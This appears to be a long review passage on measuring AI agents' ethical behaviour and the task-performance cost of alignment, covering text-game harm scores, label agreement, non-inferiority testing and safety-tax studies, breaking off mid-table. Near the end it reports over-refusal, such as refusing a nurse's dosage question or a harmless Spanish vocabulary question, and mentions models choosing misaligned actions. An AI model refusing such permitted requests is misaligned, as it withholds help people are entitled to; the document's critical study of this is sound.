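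In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built GALAD, an agent whose command generator learned to avoid harmful commands. They reported that it did less harm and had slightly higher completion than earlier agents. For a fairer comparison, they also gave CMPS, one of the earlier agents, a command generator trained on additional game transcripts. Its completion rose by 7%, from 3.39% to 3.62%, while its harm rose by 46%, from 1.48 to 2.16. Greater exposure, as measured by completion, can therefore explain only a small part of the increase in harm. Ammanabrolu and colleagues suggest that the additional transcripts biased the agent towards harmful commands.

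The ratio also becomes unstable when completion is close to zero. If the random agent had completed 0.44% instead of 0.88%, its relative immorality would have doubled to 6.25. The same change of 0.44 percentage points would barely change the expert's ratio. For individual games, the ratio is often meaningless. NAIL, the agent with hand-written rules, has zero or negative completion in 10 of the 25 games, which gives it an infinite or negative ratio. In *Starcross*, CALM does 10.76 points of harm with a completion of −0.09%, and CMPS does 1.47 with −0.16%, so their ratios are about −120 and −9. Since lower is supposed to be better, CALM would rank far ahead of CMPS despite doing seven times as much harm. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by averaging harm and completion over all games before dividing, but a paper that reports the ratio for each game can't.

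Even when the denominators are not too small, the ratio can improve without any fall in harm. Soft Shaping, another variant of CMPS, reduces each command's value in proportion to the immorality score the classifier gives it, with no threshold. It does 2.42 points of harm and completes 3.08%, while Utility Shaping does 2.44 and completes 3.96%. Utility Shaping's relative immorality is therefore 22% lower, at 0.62 against 0.79, entirely because it completes more, even though its harm is slightly higher.

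A paper that uses relative immorality should therefore report harm and completion next to it. Harm per action would help distinguish reckless agents from those that play for longer. The best correction for exposure would probably be how often the agent picks a harmful action when the game offers both harmful and harmless ones. This should be fairly easy to calculate in MACHIAVELLI, which has fixed lists of choices, but it is harder in Jiminy Cricket, where the choices depend on what the agent's command generator proposes.

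### Whether people agree with the labels

All these measures rely on the benchmark's labels being correct. Ammanabrolu and colleagues checked the labels in Jiminy Cricket by drawing 210 situations that carry a moral label in the source code. They showed each situation and the 15 turns before it to five crowdworkers from a pool of 71. The workers decided whether the player's actions were morally relevant and, if so, whether they were good or bad, whom they affected and how severe they were. Their instructions contained the examples that the original annotators had used.

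The workers considered 81% of the situations morally relevant. Their agreement with the original labels, and with each other, fell as the labels became more detailed:

| Part of the label | Match with original | Agreement between workers | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (good or bad) | 67% | 83% | 0.30 |
| Valence and target | 50% | 70% | 0.30 |
| Valence, target and severity | 24% | 35% | 0.17 |

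Krippendorff's alpha measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The workers agreed on valence 83% of the time, but an alpha of 0.30 implies that they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance. Workers could also tick several boxes, and Ammanabrolu and colleagues counted any overlap between two workers as agreement. They call the result moderate, but by the usual convention an alpha below about 0.67 is too low for even tentative conclusions.

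Some of the mismatch with the original labels comes from context rather than error. The original labels ignore justifying reasons, while the workers saw what had led up to each act and may have found some acts justified. But context can't explain why the workers disagreed with each other so often about severity, since they all read the same transcripts.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues responded by dropping severity and judging actions by valence alone. This is partly why CALM's harm score is 2.35 in their paper and 3.13 in the original. They also published results that include severity and report that the trends stay the same.

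The check supports a claim that one agent takes clearly fewer actions that the annotators marked as bad, but it gives much less support to claims that depend on severity. CMPS's lead over the simple reward penalty, 1.90 against 2.15, could come partly from acts that one annotator would rate 1 and another 2. Random errors in the labels affect both agents and mostly make the difference between them harder to detect. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because a classifier trained on similar moral judgements may make the same mistakes as the annotators, and those mistakes would then improve the agent's score. This is some risk for CMPS, since Hendrycks led the work on both Jiminy Cricket and ETHICS, the data set used to train its classifier.

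The check covered only situations that already had a label, so it could not detect immoral actions that the annotators had missed. The transcripts came from an agent following a walkthrough, and an agent that is stuck gets into different situations. Also, 70% of the workers were white and 66% were liberal, and Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that the games and labels lean heavily towards Western norms.

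ETHICS also has problems with its labels. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), who both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random examples from each of the three parts meant to represent a moral theory. In the utilitarianism part, which asks which of two scenarios is more pleasant, they disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the pairs and thought 17% needed more context. In the deontology part, a model could label 18% of the examples correctly using only information about what is physically impossible. The utilitarianism results matter for Utility Shaping, whose model learned from that part. CMPS learned from the part on everyday morality, which Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin didn't relabel.

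They also object to the names. Only hedonistic utilitarians think pleasure and pain are all that matters, and utilitarians can care about rules and character as well, as long as they justify both by their consequences. So a researcher who trains an agent on pleasantness ratings shouldn't call the agent utilitarian. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin add that knowing moral theory is different from acting morally, which is a good reason to test agents in games as well as with questions.

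### Bad episodes behind a good average

Jiminy Cricket's harm score is an average over episodes, as are most figures in the field. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether agents with similar averages can differ in their worst episodes. They used Craftax, a fast survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures, and added three dilemmas, each with a rule against something that should earn points:

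- In No Killing, the agent must not kill harmless animals such as cows, although it can get food by farming instead.
- In Sustainability, it may harvest eight units of wood per episode, and every further unit is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, it must not kill a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away.

They compared four ways of training an agent to follow these rules. The simplest subtracts 10 points from the reward for each violation. One version ends the episode at the first violation, another ends it at the fourth, and a third lets play continue. A weight sweep trains separate agents with the penalty multiplied by 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. A Lagrangian method sets a limit on the average number of violations per episode, then raises the penalty during training when the average is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below.

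The fourth method applies the budget to every episode separately. In the version that allows k violations, an episode is worth

u = σ(12·(k + 0.5 − v))·R − v,

where R is the game return, v is the number of violations, and σ is the logistic function, which is close to 1 for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. Take an episode with a return of 34 and a budget of one violation. With one violation, the episode is worth about 32.9. With two, σ drops to 0.0025 and the episode is worth −1.9, so a second violation wipes out nearly all the credit for playing well. The agent learns to maximise the average of u. A string of clean episodes can't buy it a bad one, as they can under a budget for the average.

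Singh and colleagues trained every configuration with three seeds, 183 runs in all, and scored all the agents in the same environment. A detector counted violations but gave no penalties and never ended an episode, so an agent whose training had stopped at the first violation had the same chance as any other to commit a second. The detector identified violations from creature deaths. Craftax's built-in achievement flags register only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so an agent that killed six cows would have the same record as an agent that killed one. This would hide the episodes the study was meant to find.

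Without any ethical training, the agent scored 37.05 and killed a harmless animal in 95% of No Killing episodes. The trained agents all fell on roughly the same curve of mean return against mean violations, and adding the per-episode agents barely increased the hypervolume, a measure of how much ground a set of results covers. Singh and colleagues expected this, because in theory some linear weighting of reward and penalty can reach every point on that curve. The differences appeared in the distribution over about 2,400 episodes per agent:

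| Agent (No Killing) | Return | Any violation | More than one | Worst-decile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 ± 0.07 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 ± 0.03 |
| Weight sweep, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 ± 0.20 |

The paper gives two values for the 56% figure. One table has 0.48 for the per-episode agent, and another has 0.56 for that agent and 0.48 for the Lagrangian. The higher value is probably right, because it fits the reported standard deviation slightly better and the per-episode agent also has the slightly higher violation rate per step (0.0017 against 0.0016).

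If so, the per-episode agent kills in more episodes than the Lagrangian and slightly more on average, but it has a lower mean in the worst tenth of episodes because it almost never kills twice in one episode. This fits its training, which deducts only one point for the first kill. If 0.4% of all episodes contain two kills, they make up 4% of the worst tenth, and if the rest of that tenth contain one kill each, the mean is 1.04. Out of every 1,000 episodes, the per-episode agent exceeds its limit in about 4 and the Lagrangian in about 13, although nobody trained the Lagrangian to respect a per-episode limit.

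The much larger gap to the weight-sweep agent is harder to interpret. On the shared curve, more return comes with more violations, so this agent's higher return makes its harm figures look worse, although Singh and colleagues say it makes the comparison generous to the agent. The agent commits 0.0030 violations per step, about 1.8 times as many as the per-episode agent, so its worst-decile mean of 2.20 reflects a higher average as well as a longer tail. A stricter weight-sweep agent with a return of 32.9 has a worst-decile mean of 1.18. The closely matched Lagrangian agent gives a cleaner comparison, and the difference there is real but small.

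Singh and colleagues also tested whether the per-episode agent's shorter tail comes from its access to running totals of reward and violations, which the other agents lack. They gave the same information to a weight-sweep agent, and its worst-decile mean was 1.12 at a return of 32.5, close to that of the ordinary version. This suggests that the extra information doesn't explain the shorter tail.

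Avoiding nearly all violations lowers the return by 5.2 to 6.2 points with every method, or about 16%. Allowing one violation per episode reduces the loss to 2.90 ± 1.06 points for the per-episode agent, compared with 2.72 ± 1.70 for the Lagrangian (95% intervals from three seeds). Singh and colleagues conclude that the per-episode guarantee "costs nothing" on average, but with intervals this wide, it could easily lower the return by an extra point. They also estimate that an approximation in the per-episode training biases returns by up to 3 or 4 points, which is more than the whole loss. Allowing more violations didn't help. With two and four allowed, the return was 34.0 and 33.2, while the worst-decile mean rose to 1.50 and 2.10. Most of what the agent gains by killing seems to come from the first animal.

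The other two dilemmas provide weaker evidence. In Sustainability, the per-episode agent has a worst-decile mean of 1.14 against the Lagrangian's 3.73, a much bigger difference than in No Killing. But the agents made little use of their budget, and one seed collapsed, although the paper says elsewhere that every family of methods converged without collapse. The 1.14 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the per-episode agent exceeds one violation in 10% of episodes, since the worst tenth should then average at least two. The 10% may refer to episodes with at least one violation, or the three seeds may have behaved very differently.

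In Proportional Force, even the agent without ethical training attacks from too far away in only about 14 of every million steps, so there is almost nothing to improve and every method looks ethical. A paper should always report how often the agent without ethical training breaks the rule, because a method's low violation count means little if that agent rarely breaks it either.

This dilemma did expose a flaw in a variant that learns its utility function from examples. Singh and colleagues used their own rule to pick the better episode in each of many pairs, then trained a small network to reproduce these choices. In the examples for Proportional Force, no episode had more than one violation. The network rated three violations above one when the return was high, and the agent trained on it lost about 1.5 points of return without becoming any safer.

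Singh and colleagues argue that averages are the wrong target for ethics because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. They accept averages for constraints on long-run behaviour, such as a power or bandwidth budget, where low use in one episode can make up for a violation in another. Their argument is a convincing reason not to let good deeds cancel out harm, but a less convincing reason to care how harm is distributed across episodes. If two cows die, it makes no difference to them whether they die in the same episode, and a plain total counts both deaths.

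The concentration of violations in a few episodes matters more when damage grows faster than the number of violations, as when a forest recovers from light felling but not from heavy felling. It also matters when each episode affects a different person. If each episode is one patient's treatment, a low average does not lessen the harm to a patient who suffered ten violations. A paper that relies on a worst-decile mean should explain why concentrated harm is worse in its setting and also report the ordinary mean.

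The worst-decile mean can also hide very rare disasters. An agent that kills 20 animals in one episode out of 1,000, and none in the others, has a worst-decile mean of 0.2. Reporting the worst single episode would reveal the 20 deaths.

### The objection that no benchmark can measure ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that it is impossible to build a benchmark for whether a system is ethical. A benchmark compares a system's outputs with correct answers. To measure ethics, those answers would have to be moral facts that researchers can discover. This assumes moral realism, the view that moral claims can be true independently of what anyone thinks.

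Many philosophers reject moral realism. Emotivists hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, while error theorists hold that all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side, but they argue that AI researchers assume realism, a controversial position, usually without noticing. If realism is false, a benchmark can only measure agreement with the people who wrote the labels.

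One could object that correct answers don't need metaphysics, since a computer can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses even though unicorns don't exist. In their 2025 version, LaCroix and Luccioni answer that the pictures are real and that people largely agree on what a unicorn looks like. The equivalent for ethics would be data about preferences or social conventions. They concede that it may be possible to benchmark conventions, but these vary between groups, and researchers who say "ethical" usually mean something more objective.

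Their other argument, which doesn't depend on metaethics, is that no data set can cover the endless rare situations in the real world, so a system could pass every test and still do something terrible in a case nobody foresaw. This is true, but it applies equally to tests of driving or medical diagnosis. It limits what a researcher can conclude about behaviour outside the test, but it doesn't make the test meaningless.

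The metaethical argument is strong against a paper that calls its agent "ethical" without further explanation, but it has little force against one that claims compliance with stated norms. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves recommend claims of the latter kind, in the form "Model M aligns with the set of values V in context C". For CMPS, such a claim might be that in 25 Infocom games, with at most 100 actions per episode, the agent did less harm to others than CALM, according to severity labels that students assigned without regard to justifying reasons. An emotivist and a moral realist could both accept this. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to such a claim when they warn that their labels don't represent absolute or unchanging moral judgements, though their paper's title and conclusion refer simply to moral behaviour.

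The unicorn reply also makes agreement something researchers can measure. If people largely agreed about which acts in these games are bad, the labels would be good data about a shared convention, whatever the truth about moral facts. For Jiminy Cricket, an alpha of 0.30 shows only weak agreement. Agreement may be higher for blatant acts such as murder than for borderline ones such as eavesdropping. Publishing agreement figures for each type of act would show which parts of the harm score rest on consensus.

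In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) similarly argue that benchmarks should state their value choices, since even ideas like dignity and public benefit mean different things in different cultures. They also want researchers to report moral trade-offs openly instead of combining several values into one number, because the values usually have no common scale. By that standard, MACHIAVELLI's separate scores for power, disutility and violations are better than a single total. Ghasemi and Crowley would also test whether good behaviour lasts when the incentives or the other agents change, which none of the six measures captures unless researchers run the agent again under the new conditions.

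Compliance with a precisely stated norm is easy to check, even if the norm is a poor one. The Craftax detector can apply the five-tile rule without human judgement, but the rule depends only on distance. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, an agent therefore violates the rule when it kills a distant archer who is already shooting at it.

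## Measuring what the task lost

Claiming an ethical gain also means claiming that the agent still does its job. Authors usually support this by showing that the task score barely changed, but that is informative only if the test could have detected a loss.

### Tests that leave little to lose

In Jiminy Cricket, CALM completes 3.68% of the games and random play 0.88%. CALM's gain over random play is therefore only 2.80 percentage points, and an intervention can't lower its score by much more than that. In some games, there is no gain to lose. In *Infidel*, for example, the rule-based agent, CALM, CMPS and CMPS with the oracle all complete 0.38%. This is a floor effect, meaning that the scores are so close to the bottom of the scale that a harmful change hardly shows.

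A competent player would have more to lose. If every rewarded action in the expert walkthroughs earned equal points, a player who skipped the 17.2% that are immoral would lose about 17 points of completion. The loss would be smaller where a harmless route exists and larger where later puzzles depend on the skipped action. False alarms would add to the loss, because at the threshold Hendrycks and colleagues chose, a skilled player under CMPS would have to find a way around one in ten of the innocent moves on the winning path. These are rough guesses, and nobody has measured the actual loss, but they suggest it is far above 0.04 points.

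The per-game results, however, offer some evidence that the performance loss doesn't grow as agents progress further. In the seven games where CALM completes more than 5%, it averages 7.72% and CMPS averages 7.78% (calculated from the published table). But this range is narrow, since CALM never completes more than 12% of any game, and in Craftax avoiding nearly all violations reduced the return by about 16%.

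Easy tests have the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. Suppose a model can solve maths problems up to difficulty 8, and the test stops at difficulty 5. If safety training lowers the model's limit to difficulty 6, it still gets full marks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that they barely separate the best models any more. Saturation can happen well below 100%, so a test may fail to show a difference even when models score only 90%.

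Medical researchers call a test's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of telemedicine trials, lists a lack of assay sensitivity and small samples among the reasons why a trial that finds no difference hasn't shown that a treatment is just as good. Machine ethics researchers could check a benchmark's sensitivity by deliberately damaging an agent, for example by replacing a tenth of its actions with random ones. If the score doesn't fall, the benchmark can't support a claim of no loss. The Soft Shaping variant unintentionally provided a similar check on Jiminy Cricket when it brought completion down to 3.08%, so the benchmark can probably detect losses at least that large.

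### Setting a limit on the loss

Even a sensitive test needs enough data. A standard significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the two agents were equally good. With only three noisy training runs, almost no difference would be surprising, so "no significant difference" may only mean that the researchers did too few runs.

Researchers often claim equivalence without testing for it properly. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67%, the conclusion of equivalence rested on a non-significant difference, and only 23% used a suitable test with a limit on the difference set in advance. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original.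 None stated how large a difference would still count as equal.

A non-inferiority test requires researchers to show that any loss in performance is acceptably small. They choose a margin M, the largest loss they would accept, then measure D, the new agent's score minus the old one's, and calculate a confidence interval for D. They may claim non-inferiority only if the lower end of the interval is above −M. To claim equivalence, they need the whole interval to lie between −M and +M. Many researchers use a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% risk of error at each end, while *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95%. *Through the looking glass* points out that proving a loss of exactly zero would take an infinite sample.

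The published results for CMPS are detailed enough to work through an example:

1. Subtracting CALM's completion from that of CMPS in each of the 25 games gives 25 differences, from −2.10 in *Sherlock* to +1.87 in *Hitchhiker*.
2. Their mean is −0.044 and their standard deviation 0.96, so the standard error is 0.96 / √25 = 0.19.
3. For 25 values, a 90% interval extends 1.71 standard errors to each side, from −0.37 to +0.28.

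CMPS passes with a margin of 0.5 points but fails with a margin of 0.28 points, which is a tenth of CALM's lead over random play. The data rule out a loss of more than about 13% of what CALM had learned, which is decent support for the original claim for agents at this level. The interval treats the games as a sample of similar games. This is an illustration rather than a real test, because the margins were chosen after the results were known. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on language models' activations, also added a margin after seeing its results, ±7 points at a reviewer's suggestion, and labelled the analysis exploratory for that reason.

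Drug trials have a useful rule for choosing M. According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, the margin should be smaller than the lowest plausible estimate of the standard drug's advantage over a placebo. Otherwise a drug that does nothing could pass. In a text game, the equivalent of a placebo is random play. Random play trails CALM by only 2.80 points in Jiminy Cricket, so a margin of three points would pass an agent that had learned nothing. The same margin would be demanding in MACHIAVELLI, where the reward-trained agent leads random play by 17.7 points.

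For question-and-answer benchmarks, Singh gives the number of questions needed:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)·√d / M)²

Here d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. The constants correspond to a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of passing if the models are equally good. In one of his experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored only 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths questions. But exactly one of them was right on 17.7% of the questions, and the differences almost cancelled out. Showing equivalence within two points would take 2,730 questions. Safety training may well change more answers than compression does, in which case the test would need even more questions. A paper should also report how many answers changed in each direction, because a model that gets worse at arithmetic and better at trivia can keep the same total score.

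### The alignment tax

In language model research, the task cost goes by the name of alignment tax, or safety tax if the training is about safety. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

Δ_tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after),

where Φ is the model's score on a stated set of general tests. A positive result means that the model got worse. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the mean score over several benchmarks and requires that they don't overlap with the alignment data.

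Some researchers count only losses. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a model that improves has a tax of zero. This is reasonable for a single result but misleading for an average. If scores vary randomly by two points, about half of all interventions with no real effect will seem to lower performance and the rest will count as zero, so the average tax will be positive even though the true tax is zero. The signed version avoids this and can also record the negative taxes that, according to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers sometimes find.

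Yuan (2026) applied an equivalence test to this question in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*. He trained a model with 4 billion parameters on pairs of better and worse answers about company filings. This is ordinary preference training, not safety training, but the measurement problem is the same. He set a margin of ±5 points beforehand, trained with eight seeds (he had seen pilot results for two of them), and tested three tasks with 160 questions each. A task passed only if two 90% intervals fell within the margin, one for variation between training runs and one for variation between questions.

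| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change | Interval over runs | Interval over questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Choosing one of five labels | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Fact extraction passes and labelling fails badly. For tool calls, both intervals exclude zero, so the loss is real, but it may or may not exceed five points. A significance test would have shown only that there was a loss, and tool calls would have passed if judged by the interval over training runs alone. The mean change over all three tasks is −11.4 points, but −2.0 without labelling, so a researcher who happened to leave that task out would have reported a small loss.

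Yuan also shows that scoring can make task performance appear to drop when it hasn't. Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to fall to 61.6%, but the model had only changed the style of its answers. When the scorer treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer, accuracy was 98.8%.

### How the tax changes with the model, the training and the tests

Sun and colleagues designed a training method to reduce the tax. At each step, ordinary training moves the model's weights in the direction that most improves safety, which it gets from the gradient g of the safety loss. Their method, OGPSA, also calculates gradients on a few hundred ordinary examples of helpful and truthful answers. It then removes the part of the safety gradient that lies in those directions:

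g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg),

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the ordinary gradients. Take an invented model with two weights. If g is (3, 4) and performance on ordinary tasks depends only on the first weight, what remains is (0, 4), so safety training changes only the second weight. The protection is approximate, since it holds for small steps and for the kinds of examples that the researchers chose.

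They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 10,000 safety examples and three training recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to prefer the better of two answers. The third recipe applies one after the other. The table shows the tax as the mean loss in points over six general benchmarks, calculated from their published scores.

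| Training | Qwen | Qwen with OGPSA | Llama | Llama with OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| DPO | 1.7 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 5.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 1.4 |

Of the ordinary recipes, DPO reduces task performance the least for Qwen and by far the most for Llama. Testing only one of the two models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

The choice of tests matters just as much. After SFT and DPO, Qwen loses 1.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 12.4 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions. With OGPSA, it loses 2.9 points on MMLU and 0.4 on IFEval. A researcher who looked only at MMLU would conclude that OGPSA makes the tax worse. Llama gains 4 points on the science questions in GPQA, which is a negative tax.

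OGPSA doesn't seem to achieve this by giving up safety. After SFT and DPO, Qwen's mean score over four safety tests is 88.4 without OGPSA and 87.8 with it, while Llama's is about 80 either way. The headline result is less solid. Qwen's reported average gain over all ten tests rises from 33.98% to 42.74%, but about 86% of this increase comes from SimpleQA, where the score rises from 0.53 to 3.03 out of 100. This is another floor effect, and averaging relative changes magnifies it.

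The baseline also needs to be labelled clearly. The definition compares the safe model with a pre-trained one, but the experiments start from models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions and behave safely. The table therefore shows only the performance lost through additional safety training, because any loss from the developers' own training is already in the baseline.

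### Reasoning models

The most alarming figures come from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs. They trained one version on DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed thought leads straight to a refusal, and another on SafeChain, which contains long reasoning. The harm score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, as judged by another model. Accuracy is the mean score on two mathematics tests and one science test.

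| Model | Accuracy (%) | Harm score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal removes almost all the harm but lowers accuracy by 30.9 points, more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain removes about half of the harm and lowers accuracy by 7.1 points. The SafeChain version is still 15.6 points more accurate than the original Qwen model, so its tax is negative against that baseline, but it is also nearly twice as harmful. Both baselines are legitimate, but comparing with the original model measures the combined effect of reasoning and safety training rather than the effect of safety training alone.

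The experiment can't show that the safety content itself lowers accuracy, because every DirectRefusal example also teaches the model to think briefly, which is bad for hard maths problems whatever the topic of the training data. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples with equally short thoughts would separate the two effects. The literature is divided on the effect of short reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off.

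Huang and colleagues also tried SafeChain on two other reasoning models. DeepSeek-32B lost 1.01 points on GPQA, from 55.56% to 54.55%. The percentages fit a test of 198 questions, so the difference is two answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and resembled what DeepSeek-32B would have written anyway. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points and its harm score rose from 29.5 to 30.5, so it lost performance without becoming safer. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues did not find this.

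### Alignment in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened much earlier. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using synthetic documents for about 1% of the data. In these documents, AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. They asked the trained models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which they had written no documents.

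The paper describes the safety tax as minimal, with an average loss of at most 4 percentage points over seven benchmarks. Its published scores, which are rounded to whole percentages, suggest an average loss of about 4.6 points for the version trained with synthetic documents throughout, and about 2 points for two versions that got them only near the end of training.

Some of the individual losses are large. In the version trained this way throughout, accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, falls from 66% to 55%. PIQA offers two options per question, so guessing scores 50%, and the model's lead over guessing shrinks from 16 points to 5. The average hides this partly because it includes PopQA, a test of obscure facts where the baseline model scores only 11% and so can fall by at most 11 points. The paper also describes MMLU scores as "largely consistent", although they drop from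 53% to 47% in both late versions.

It is unclear how much of this loss is real. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't repeat pretraining runs to see how much scores vary by chance, because each run takes about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip. They also point out that the original data mix had been tuned on several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores. They had trained another model on the same amount of text about badly behaved AIs, which would be a good control, but they left it out of their main table of capabilities. The evidence supports a large effect on the answers to their questions and a modest average drop in capability, with possible serious damage to particular skills.

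In these studies, how much performance a model loses to alignment depends on the training method. The loss can be close to zero, as with OGPSA and DPO on Llama, but a crude method can erase everything a model gained from reasoning training. All the models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the size of the loss in the largest models of 2026.

### Costs that capability scores miss

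A model can keep its benchmark scores and still become less useful by refusing harmless requests. For example, it might refuse to tell a nurse the lethal dose of a drug, even though the nurse has a good reason to ask. A maths test won't reveal this problem because none of its questions sound dangerous enough to be refused. Researchers can measure it by asking harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and comparing the share the model refuses before and after training.

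Over-refusal can even be mistaken for an ethical gain. Huang and colleagues give a question asking what the "f word" is in Spanish as an example of a harmful question. They say that answering it "clearly violates the safety rule", but a language learner might well want to know. If a harm score counts every refusal of such a question as a success, some of the measured gain is actually lost task performance. CMPS's false alarms are the same problem in text games.

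Interventions can also increase running time. Those that act during use need extra computation at every step. If CALM proposes 30 commands at each of 100 steps, the CMPS classifier has to score up to 3,000 sentences per episode. Methods that act during training need the extra computation only once. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, OGPSA 2 hours 56 minutes, and the common remedy of mixing in general data 4 hours 5 minutes. OGPSA processed only 11% more text than plain SFT but took 61% longer, so a paper that reports only the amount of text would understate the extra time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sensibly requires a method claimed to be efficient to use less of some resource and also pass a non-inferiority test on its results.

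Tice and colleagues count engineering effort as part of the tax, because developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits into their existing process. Their method needs no new algorithm, but they had to generate almost 15 million documents for it. Effort is hard to measure, but authors can list the extra data, models and settings their method requires.

Training a model towards one value can shift others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, built 29,568 test cases from 264 everyday scenes in 12 countries. Each case pairs a scene with an action that supports or violates one of 56 specific values, grouped under ten broad ones such as security, power and tradition. Four language models rated the actions before and after an intervention, usually a prompt with examples that favour or suppress one value.

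One of their measures divides the average shift in another value by the gain in the target value. If an intervention raises security by 0.10 and lowers self-direction by 0.05, the result for self-direction is −0.5. Their main measure captures whether values move together:

nVAT = ‖R‖ / √10

R is a table of correlations, across test cases, between the shifts in each pair of the ten values, and ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

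Chen and Shen find that interventions with similar gains can have different taxes. When they trained a Qwen model with DPO to care less about power, two checkpoints had gains of 0.105 and 0.109 but nVAT scores of 0.134 and 0.158. The differences between prompts are less convincing, since nearly all the scores lie between 0.09 and 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02. The couplings between values also seem weak. The formula as printed can't give a result below 1, because every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the published scores presumably leave out these self-correlations. A score of 0.12 would then mean a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two different values.

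The measure also doesn't distinguish good side effects from bad ones. Chen and Shen defend this by arguing that any unintended movement is a loss of control. But correlations miss a shift that is the same everywhere. If an intervention reduced the weight a model gives to freedom equally in every scene, the change would show up in the simpler ratio but not in nVAT. The average shift in each untargeted value is therefore more useful for reporting what was lost.

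### What a statement of cost must contain

Researchers reporting a loss in task performance need to name the two agents or models they compared and the tests they used, and give the score for each test as well as the average. They need to include the score for random play or guessing and the highest possible score, to show how much performance could have fallen. They should state the largest loss they would accept and when they chose that limit, and compare it with a confidence interval for the measured loss. They should also report needless refusals, added running time and shifts in other values, or state that they didn't measure them. Publishing the result for every question or episode, as Singh recommends, lets others apply a different limit.

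For CMPS, such a statement could read: "In 25 Infocom games with at most 100 actions per episode, CMPS completed 3.64% and CALM 3.68%, compared with 0.88% for random play and 100% for an expert. The difference between CMPS and CALM is −0.04 points, with a 90% interval over games of −0.37 to +0.28. We set no margin in advance. The classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless actions in the expert walkthroughs, and we did not measure how much performance an agent that plays well would lose."

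## Stating the result in percentages

A harm score of 3.13 means little to readers who don't know the benchmark, so authors usually convert their results to percentages for the abstract. They can do this in several ways that give very different numbers. The papers that introduced CMPS and GALAD both make mistakes in this conversion, although both agents improved on their predecessors.

### Three percentages from one result

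Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of scenes and completes 20% of the game. After an intervention, it breaks the rule in 8% of scenes and completes 25%.

| Calculation | Formula | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
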